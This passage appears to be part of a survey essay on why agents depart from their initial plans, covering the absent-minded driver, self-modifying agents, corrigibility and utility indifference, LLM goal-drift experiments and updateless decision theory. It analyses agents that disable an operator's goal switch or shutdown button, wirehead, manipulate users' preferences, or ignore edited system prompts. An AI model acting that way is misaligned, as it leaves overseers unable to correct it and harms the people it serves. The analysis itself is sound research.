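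The reply also depends on the 0.6, which is the first junction's share of all junction visits over many trips. The driver could instead keep each possible trip at its original probability and divide that equally among the junctions on it. The probability of being at the first junction is then 2/3, and continuing looks better than exiting, with an expected payoff of 5/3 rather than 4/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein show that an agent who forms beliefs in this second way can accept repeated bets that lose money on average.

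Passing Aumann and colleagues' test doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Wei Dai points out in the post *The Absent-Minded Driver* that in other problems several choices may pass, though only one is best when judged from the start. If the driver can't randomise, no choice passes, although always continuing is still the best plan. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, finds that the best advance policy can fail the test when the agent's confusion is lopsided, for example when a driver recognises the first junction on reaching it but can't rule it out at the second.

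Dai proposes instead that the driver remember or recompute the best advance policy at each junction and follow it. This gives an expected payoff of 4/3, and the driver needs no belief about which junction it is. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to that policy is the right rule of behaviour. A designer who can add memory should do so, because a driver who could record having passed one junction would get home every time, for a payoff of 4.

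## Check whether the objective can change during the task

An agent's objective can change during a task. Someone may edit its goal, experience may change what a user wants from it, or the agent may gradually start pursuing something else. A replanner then departs from its initial policy because it is solving a different problem. Hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, reverses an agent's choices even though the discounting rule stays the same.

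How the agent responds in advance to such a change depends on which objective it uses to judge the future. Suppose an agent is about to make 10 units of A. With probability 0.5, its operator will switch its goal before it starts, and it will make 10 units of B instead. The agent can prevent the switch by giving up 1 unit immediately.

| How the agent judges the future | Value of allowing the switch | Value of preventing it |
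|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 5 | 9 |
| By whichever goal it will have at the time | 10 | 9 |
| By its present goal, plus compensation of 10 if the switch happens | 10 | 9 |
| By its present goal, counting only the next step | 0 | −1 |

Only the agent in the top row prevents the switch, and it would give up as much as 5 units to do so. An agent can also mix the first two ways of judging. If it gives weight w to its present goal and 1 − w to its later one, allowing the switch is worth 10 − 5w, so the agent prevents the switch whenever w is above 0.2.

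After preventing the switch, the agent follows its initial policy exactly, even though it has just disabled the operator's means of correcting it.

The agent could also accept the switch without diverging if its initial objective were to make A until the operator says otherwise, and then make B. Its policy would depend on the operator's instruction, much as the driver's policy depends on the bridge. But unlike the driver, who can't affect the bridge, the agent may be able to affect the instruction.

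### Agents that can modify themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can change their own goals. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also picks the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
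- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action that installs a new policy π′ is

E[ u + γ V(π′) ],

where u is the present utility function's score for the next step, γ is the discount factor and V(π′) is the value of everything π′ will do afterwards, also scored by the present function. The ignorant agent puts its old policy in place of π′. The hedonistic agent puts its new utility function in place of the present one.

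Suppose the agent's task is to win at chess, and a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent makes the change, because no way of playing chess can beat a score of 1 at every step. The ignorant agent expects to play equally good chess either way, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, because after the change it would have no reason to win.

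Like Strotz's spendthrift, the ignorant agent wrongly forecasts its own later choices. The realistic agent resembles a sophisticated planner, except that it can also choose its later self.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof resembles that of the principle of optimality. Their model gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that would act badly after any of them would lower the agent's expected score. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't modify its utility function if it requires a strict gain to do so. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

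The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it doesn't cover changes that people make to the agent. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

Everitt and colleagues point out that realistic agents have problems too. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist correction, like the agent in the top row of the table. If the designers meant the agent to learn its utility function over time, it will prefer to stop learning, because acting on any later version of the function would serve its present one less well.

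### Compensating the agent for a switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for a utility function that would make an agent accept the simplest correction, being shut down by a button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

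"Corrigibility" rejects two simple ways to stop an agent from resisting changes to its objective. One is to penalise deception and manipulation. The agent would still gain by changing what its programmers believe, so it would have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that had to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turned out to involve, might investigate which drugs produce the most of it, and would still resist when the programmers tried to stop it drugging people.

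A third possibility is to give the agent a fixed payoff c if someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some payoff to make a press less likely if c is too low, and to make one more likely if c is too high. In the opening example, allowing the switch is now worth 5 + 0.5c, and preventing it is still worth 9. If the agent can also give up 1 unit to make the switch certain, doing so is worth c − 1. The agent then prevents the switch if c is below 8 and triggers it if c is above 12. If interfering takes k units instead of 1, these limits become 10 − 2k and 10 + 2k. When k is close to 0, the agent will therefore leave the switch alone only if c is almost exactly 10.

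*Utility indifference* tries to calculate the right payoff. Stuart Armstrong's original version, as described in LessWrong's *utility indifference*, scores the agent by its old goal X if nobody presses the switch. If somebody does, it scores the agent by the new goal Y plus a correction,

θ = (best expected score on X) − (best expected score on Y).

If the agent could make 10 units of A but 30 units of B, θ would be −20. The agent would then score 10 either way, so it would have no reason to seek the switch. According to the same entry, the proposal posed the problem clearly but did not solve it.

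One fault is that indifference is easily upset. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that gives the agent the reward it would have expected from the button state onwards. This agent would accept shutdown if avoiding the button slightly reduced its reward, but would avoid shutdown if it could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else. In the opening example, if dismantling the switch yielded parts worth 0.5, the agent would compare 10.5 with 10 and dismantle it.

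Another fault is that an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe an agent that changes goals smoothly because it acts as if it did not expect the change. Such an agent wouldn't set aside materials for making B, even if the switch were almost certain. It also has no reason to make sure that agents it builds will obey the switch. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a full solution would make the agent want to keep the switch working, which indifference doesn't do.

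*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can make an agent obey shutdown instructions and benefit its user, but guaranteeing the required conditions would already solve much of the problem. When the agent expects no shutdown, its behavior must keep the user vigilant and able to shut down both the agent and anything it has built. The agent must also treat every instruction as possible and lose nothing by being cautious.

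### Objectives that the agent can influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a related problem with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot guesses correctly from their appearance two-thirds of the time. It loses 1 point whenever it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the remaining visitors, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot's score.

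When a visitor looks too young, refusing the wristband is worth 0 to the robot on average. Giving it is worth about 0.99, because the robot will almost certainly get to sell that person a drink. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by making the bar reward depend on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The method needs a correct model and a sensible default policy for the comparison. It also gives up some control, because the reward no longer depends on whether the visitor actually has a wristband.

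The same incentive can apply to people's preferences. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent designed to accept changes to its instructions may manipulate people into choosing changes that make a high score easier to get. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a variable θ to represent a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ. Since different values of θ may rank policies differently, the model by itself doesn't determine which policy is best.

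In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps is worth 100(H − 2), and this is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps.

Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can cause other kinds of influence. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it gets more attention now, while a system that looks further ahead doesn't, because clickbait makes users trust it less later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

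| Preferences that judge the system's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person in, or make them miserable later |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve them |
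| Those at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Often permits only inaction |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Encourages clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designer picks as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every possible set, none of which may be worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A system that optimizes for a person's starting preferences can still change the person, even though it gains nothing from changing those preferences for their own sake. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition persuades him to become one and keeps him at it, even though he hates the life once he is a poet and scores each step at −10.

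### The earlier objective or the later one

In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

The argument for following the earlier objective is that Alice foresaw this request and tried to bind herself against it, as Ulysses did. The assistant may also have caused her change of mind, for example by soothing her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy. If the assistant always follows the later objective, it has an incentive to shape that objective. And when an agent's goal drifts without anyone deciding to change it, the new goal has no authority.

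The main reason to follow the later objective is that the earlier one may have been a mistake. A therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences while he still approved of his unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits after he began to doubt them. The later Derek is also the one who has to live as a poet. An operator who finds a fault in an agent's goal can correct it only if the new instruction overrides the old one.

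Much of this disagreement is about how the objective changed. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical problem can make the system's influence look sinister or helpful, depending on the story attached to it, so the rewards alone can't determine which objective the agent should follow. A reasonable default is to follow the later objective if it comes from someone entitled to change the goal and the agent didn't steer them towards it, and to keep the earlier one otherwise.

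This default will sometimes be hard to apply, since a tutor or a therapist is supposed to change people's minds. Asking the person again from time to time doesn't solve the problem, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories. Some cases may have no good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that someone who has changed so much that no lasting concerns remain may be bound to choose inconsistently over time.

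### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its context. Everything that arrives later may compete with those instructions. Researchers call a growing departure from the instructed goal *goal drift*, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of accuracy over a long task.

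Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the opposite goal but no instructions to adopt it. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to companies that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over 20 runs.

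With a plain statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents that their assigned goal was their only goal, and that they should ignore the other one, almost eliminated the drift.

The agents drifted again when they had to pursue profit temporarily in order to reduce emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters before the switch, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

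The drift might come from habit rather than a new objective. Most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with random text, the agents did worse as the number of replies grew, apparently because they copied the pattern. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Models that drifted more also tended to name the wrong goal when asked at the end, which habit alone wouldn't obviously explain.

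*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but didn't sell what they already held, which looks more like a failure to carry out the objective than a change in it.

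The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

Menon and colleagues also tested editing the goal directly. After a model had spent 15 quarters maximising profit, they rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions, then ran it for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before acting. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't reason first, consistently kept maximising profit. It isn't clear whether they missed the edit or disregarded it. Either way, an operator can't assume that an edit has worked just because the agent did nothing to prevent it.

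Values from training can also conflict with the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row. A rule in the system prompt favoured one value over another, and the code contained comments arguing for the opposite value. They tested three pairs of values, with ten runs in each condition.

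GPT-5 mini increasingly broke the rule favouring speed when the comments contained arguments for security, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It showed no such drift when the rule favoured security and the arguments were for speed. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and security in some of the other tests. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, giving up privacy for more useful data.

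These agents behaved as if they had a mixed objective and the comments strengthened one side of it. But some comments claimed that auditors or the legal department had forbidden what the rule required. An agent might reasonably take such a comment as news about what its employer now wanted, so not every violation in Saebo and colleagues' experiment shows that the agent's objective had changed.

An agent that loses its instruction can also appear to drift. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that violations of a standing rule rose from 0% to 30% across seven models after software had summarised the conversation containing the rule. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter could restate the original goal at the point where the agent has drifted. If the agent returns to the goal at once, it had probably lost track of it. If it repeats the goal correctly and still acts against it, the cause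 is more likely to be habit or a competing value.

Someone who can't retrain the agent may still be able to correct it from outside. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch for drift and guide the working agents back to their overall goal, while leaving the working agents unchanged.

### Reopening the top priorities

Agents need to abandon strategies that aren't working. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) worry in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that an agent that gets good at this may also abandon the priorities that kept it aligned (pursuing the goals its designers intended).

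They picture the agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest priorities at the top and its current activity at the bottom. For example, "do what the user wants" might sit above "finish the program", which sits above "fix this function". They say the agent should step back when replanning from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time deriving the same plan again, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will drop.

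An agent that applied this criterion at every level would also reconsider its top priority. This would be harmless for a realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe, which would judge that priority by the priority itself and keep it. But another agent may behave well only because it has never examined a priority it would reject on reflection. Improving that agent's ability to escape from dead ends could suddenly make it misaligned.

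Lucassen and colleagues ran three tests on models from OpenAI. In the first, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations, starting by factoring and switching to the quadratic formula if necessary. The experimenters interrupted each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, roughly as the criterion predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't.

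The equations were supposed to be impossible to factor, but two of the solutions the paper reproduces are for equations that do factor. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo found the correct roots and then recommended another approach. The answers also varied noticeably with the wording of the question about changing approach.

The second test was a game with three levers whose noisy payouts averaged 50, 100 and 150. None of the four models tested reliably settled on the best lever, and there was no clear trend among the GPT-4 versions.

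The third test checked for circular preferences among cards in the game Dominion. Across 50 random sets of six cards, GPT-4's preferences had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the experimenters pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

Lucassen and colleagues take these results as preliminary evidence that both risk factors, stepping back by the criterion and revising unstable preferences, increase with capability. But a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Removing a cycle among cards is also weak evidence about whether a model would give up a priority such as following instructions, which needn't involve a cycle.

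No follow-up seems to have repeated the tests on later models. The goal-drift experiments don't replace them, because they pressure the agent from outside rather than making its own strategy fail. A more direct test would be to give an agent a long task, make its strategy fail in half the runs, and compare how well it keeps to an unrelated standing priority afterwards.

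## Check whether others respond to the policy

An agent can pass all the earlier checks and still lose by replanning if other people or programs act on what they expect it to do. The benchmark assumed that changing a policy after some history leaves everything else unchanged. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe economic planning where this assumption fails. The governments have a fixed objective that everyone agrees on, know what their actions will do, and take the whole future into account, but they still get worse results by choosing the best action at each date than by following a rule.

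### A government and a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott give an example about houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, levees to protect them are worth paying for. We can turn this into a small game by assigning payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to builders | Payoff to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds on the plain | 0 | 0 |
| Houses go up and the government adds levees | 3 | −4 |
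| Houses go up and the government does nothing | −5 | −10 |

If the government could commit to never adding levees, builders would stay away and society would get 0. But a government that decides again once the houses are there will add levees, because −4 is better than −10. Builders can work this out, so they build, and society gets −4. Announcing the rule doesn't help if builders expect the government to drop it.

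Game theorists call the outcome with levees *subgame-perfect*, which means that each party's strategy is best from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The rule against levees fails this test because it forbids them even after houses appear, when building them would be best. Working backwards was a safeguard in the benchmark, but here it causes the loss. The probability p of houses on the plain is 0 under the rule, but rises to 1 if the government is willing to protect houses once they are built.

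The rule is expensive if people build on the plain anyway. If they do so with probability ε, the rule costs society 10ε on average, compared with a certain cost of 4 without it, so it is worth adopting only if ε is below 0.4. A law against building there would avoid the problem.

For a two-period problem, Kydland and Prescott show exactly what replanning leaves out. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's decisions, x₁ and x₂ the public's responses, and S the social objective. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government choosing π₂ afresh ignores any effect that the expectation of π₂ had on x₁. The condition for the best initial plan contains an extra term for this effect:

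(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor measures how strongly people respond to the later decision before it is made, and the second measures how much that response matters. If either is zero, replanning does no harm.

Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than the public expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government minimises the sum of the squares of the inflation and unemployment rates. If the public expects no inflation, the government does best by creating 2.5% inflation. The public foresees this and raises its expectation until it reaches 5%, where the government no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then 5%, as it would have been with stable prices, but the sum of the squares is 50 instead of 25.

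Kydland and Prescott call the policy that replanning would leave unchanged "consistent" and the better one "optimal", so a policy they call consistent is usually the inferior one. A sophisticated planner would choose the consistent policy. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a conflict of interests between citizens.

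### The hitchhiker and the mugging

In a case from Derek Parfit, a traveller without cash is stranded in the desert. A driver offers a lift to town for 100, due on arrival, but only if the driver expects the traveller to pay. The rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller, and the driver is an excellent judge of character.

A traveller whose policy is to pay ends up with 900. A traveller who chooses afresh in town would keep the 100, because the rescue would already have happened. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert with 0. If the driver instead judges both kinds of traveller correctly only with probability q, the paying policy has an expected value of 900q and the refusing policy 1,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above about 0.53.

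*Counterfactual mugging* is harder to accept. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the paying policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

and the refusing policy is worth 0. But an agent that sees tails and chooses afresh will refuse, because it will never get the 10,000 now.

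The arrangement resembles fire insurance whose premium is due only after a year without a fire. People would want this insurance in advance but would not want to pay for it afterwards, so an insurer that couldn't enforce payment in court would offer it only to customers it expected to pay.

| Problem | Value of the best policy | Value of choosing afresh | What the others' response changes |
|---|---|---|---|
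| Flood plain | 0 | −4 | The chance that houses appear |
| Hitchhiker | 900 | 0 | The chance of reaching town |
| Counterfactual mugging | 4,950 | 0 | The payoff on heads |

The last column gives a way to check for this cause. An observer can take the point where the agent departs from its policy and ask whether a different policy at that point would have changed either the agent's chance of reaching it or what the agent received elsewhere. If not, something else caused the divergence.

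### Whether to follow through

The economist Peter Hammond defended the sophisticated traveller, who does not pay. In Hammond's view, a choice should depend only on the consequences still open to the agent, so the agent should choose as if the problem had begun at that point. In town, the traveller can keep 100 or give it away, and nothing that happened in the desert changes which is better. Like the sophisticated Ulysses, this traveller will accept a binding contract in the desert if one is available for a fee of less than 900.

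In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Sylvester Kollin points out that this agent is never inconsistent, because it never planned to pay. Wei Dai replies that, before a counterfactual mugging, the agent would still rewrite itself to pay if it could. Both points can hold, because Hammond's agent can regard rewriting itself as one more binding device. But someone who builds a sophisticated planner that can edit itself shouldn't expect it to remain a sophisticated planner.

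The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice by comparing results. Resolute travellers get 900 and sophisticated ones get 0, judged by preferences that both share and that never change. The resolute traveller's earlier and later selves also both gain, since even the later self, who pays, is in town instead of still in the desert. This argument is weaker in counterfactual mugging, because the self that sees tails loses 100 and gets nothing for it.

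Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* separates forming a plan from carrying it out. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, whether or not the person later drinks. By the afternoon the person has no reason to drink, and someone who knows this at midnight seems unable to form the intention. A defender of resolute choice would answer that intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars in exchange for a day's illness, which is reason enough to adopt the plan and follow it.

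An agent that forms the intention and then drops it does even better. A naive replanner does this because at midnight it sincerely but wrongly expects to drink. The same difference appears in the hitchhiker problem if we vary what the driver can detect.

| Traveller | Driver detects the present intention | Driver predicts the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Naive replanner | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sophisticated planner | 0 | 0 |
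| Resolute agent | 900 | 900 |

So the case for following through is much stronger when others predict what the agent will do than when they only read its current plan. A designer can't simply choose the 1,000, though, because a naive replanner gets it only if the agent is wrong about what it will do later and the driver hasn't learned how such agents behave.

Michael Bratman's defence of sticking to intentions is more limited. People have too little time to reconsider every plan, and others rely on what they have decided, so a habit of not reconsidering can be rational because of its general results. Someone who acts on that habit can be acting rationally even if reconsidering would have changed their mind. But someone who has reconsidered and sees that drinking the toxin achieves nothing shouldn't drink it. Bratman compares going ahead anyway to "rule worship", J. J. C. Smart's charge against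 people who follow a useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman thinks McClennen goes too far for reflective human planners, but suggests that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial ones.

Wei Dai's proposal, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), starts with a program that can read its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. *Updateless choice* means choosing the policy that is best by the agent's prior beliefs and following it whatever the agent later observes. Unlike resolute choice, it doesn't require the agent to have planned beforehand. An agent switched on after the coin had landed tails would work out that the best policy includes paying, and would pay. Dai's advice to the absent-minded driver is similar.

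The agent has to compare whole policies, not just responses to what it has seen. Suppose it sees the result of a coin toss and can ask for $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. If it sees heads and expects that it would have asked for $10 after tails, its best choice for heads alone is also $10. Comparing whole policies leads it to ask for $20 after either result.

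The argument for updateless choice is that no other way of choosing does better in any of these problems, judged by the prior, and that the agent never needs a binding device. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reaches a similar position while keeping a causal account of what actions do. He argues that an agent that chooses to ignore some of its observations can give others reliable assurances. He adds that AI systems are far more likely than people to have copies, and to have source code that others can read and exploit.

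Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that we can tell which choice is rational by seeing who ends up richer. In one of his cases, an agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which always holds $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the other only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more than leaving the $1,000 behind. Almost everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets a million, but Schwarz still regards their choice as irrational.

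On a conciliatory view, the two sides are answering different questions. Refusing is the best *act* after tails, while paying is part of the best *policy*, just as the government's best response to houses on the plain differs from its best rule. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly treats payment as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory that leads to the same recommendations. The conciliatory view still has to explain why an agent should choose the best act rather than follow the best policy. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the moment of decision.

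Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, rejects this truce. Demski sees an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, just as a shark's skin and teeth both help it feed. Advice that makes the decision after tails work against the decision after heads therefore sets parts of the same agent against each other. Demski also argues that a decision problem is more than beliefs and options. We should be able to insert any method of choosing into the problem and calculate what happens. In the hitchhiker problem with a perfect driver, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town, and so can't benefit from the advice not to pay.

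Demski concedes that updateless choice has a drawback. A theory of acts requires only the agent's current beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and it is unclear what that prior should contain, including which mathematical facts should count as known.

This reply seems right for a designer, who chooses the method before the coin lands and cares about both results. It is less persuasive as advice to someone who sees tails and no longer cares what would have happened on heads. The act question is the relevant one for predicting a replanning agent, because the agent answers it each time it replans.

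### Choosing a policy before thinking for long

A bounded agent can't compute the best policy from its prior all at once. It has to think, and thinking changes its beliefs. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each result a probability of 1/2 and values the paying policy at 4,950. If it first works out that the digit is even, paying looks like a loss of 100.

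*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes choosing the policy early and leaving most of the thinking until later. The method uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs.

1. Run the inductor for a short time, f(n).
2. Use its rough beliefs to estimate the expected utility of various policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better beliefs as input and returns an action.
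3. Adopt the policy with the highest estimate, run the inductor for the full time n, and let the policy choose the action.

The agent therefore commits to how it will use what it finds out, rather than to an action chosen while it is still ignorant. In the pi example, it can adopt the policy of paying if the digit is even, and then compute the digit.

It is hard to decide when the agent should choose its policy. Suppose the inductor needs 200 steps to form sensible beliefs about how the predictor works and 1,000 to find the digit. Choosing the policy at step 500 works well. At step 50, the agent may adopt something absurd, since logical inductors have essentially no guarantees about their early beliefs. At step 1,500, it already knows the digit and refuses. If the digit took only 100 steps to find, no time would work. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because the theory offers no guidance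 on choosing f.

With a suitable f, the method also handles a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. In the two-box problem with the million hidden, such an agent could calculate what the predictor had concluded, treat it as settled and take both boxes. But if the agent selects its policy using so little computation that the predictor can follow the selection, the predictor will respond to the policy. The agent then does best with a policy of leaving the $1,000.

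The method still fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent sometimes acts at random, to learn about options it wouldn't otherwise take. It would like to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses as one of these random experiments. Deliberately crossing is safe. In rough outline, Demski's proof sketch runs as follows:

- Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then never cross deliberately.
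- So if it crossed, it would be experimenting, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
- Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
- By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove a statement of the form "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stays off the bridge.

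Choosing the policy earlier delays this result, but as long as f keeps growing, the early reasoner will eventually find the proof. More generally, the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to use, so it can improve on its first choice only if that policy already allows for it.

### Commitment races

The benefit of settling a policy early depends on others settling theirs later. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when everyone tries to be first. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still swerve, but if both have thrown theirs out, they crash.

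Suppose winning is worth 0, swerving −1 and crashing −10. If both drivers wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. If a driver thinks the other will commit with probability r, committing first is worth −10r and waiting is worth −0.5 − 0.5r. Committing looks better if r is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver thinks the other is that unlikely to commit, both commit and get −10.

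In such a race, the agent that knew less about the other when it committed counts as first, and clock time matters only indirectly. Even thinking about what the other will probably do can make yielding look wise, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define a fair division slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

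Kokotajlo argues that even a system that will become very capable might make such a foolish commitment, because the race gives it a reason to commit before it is capable enough to avoid the mistake. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but they also can't bind themselves very well, whereas a program may be able to do so by altering its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is large.

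Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, came to see races to decide first as a fault in the idea of updateless choice, not just in its details. An updateless agent has an advantage over one that reacts to what it sees, but two updateless agents each try to decide before the other, with more options to compare and less time to compare them. A single agent can coordinate across heads and tails because both versions of it share a prior, but two separate agents have no such guarantee and usually need experience of each other to find out which of several possible bargains they will reach.

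Soto argues that no rule can remove the conflict between learning and strategic advantage for every prior. An agent that lets its action depend on some fact can respond better to that fact, but others may exploit the dependence. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, since that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents can learn anything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so learning should never hurt them unless another agent punishes them for it at its own expense. Soto accepted this description but replied that the agent must still decide in advance which facts may influence which actions, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's objection seems to succeed for an agent facing only a fixed predictor, but it doesn't show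 that two agents with different priors will make compatible commitments.

One commenter on Soto's essay proposed limiting the problem by being updateless about observations but not about the results of computation. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. The agent would still pay when a real coin landed tails, but not when a digit of pi was used in place of the coin. Soto doubts that everyone would adopt this restriction, since an agent that didn't might gain an advantage over those that did.

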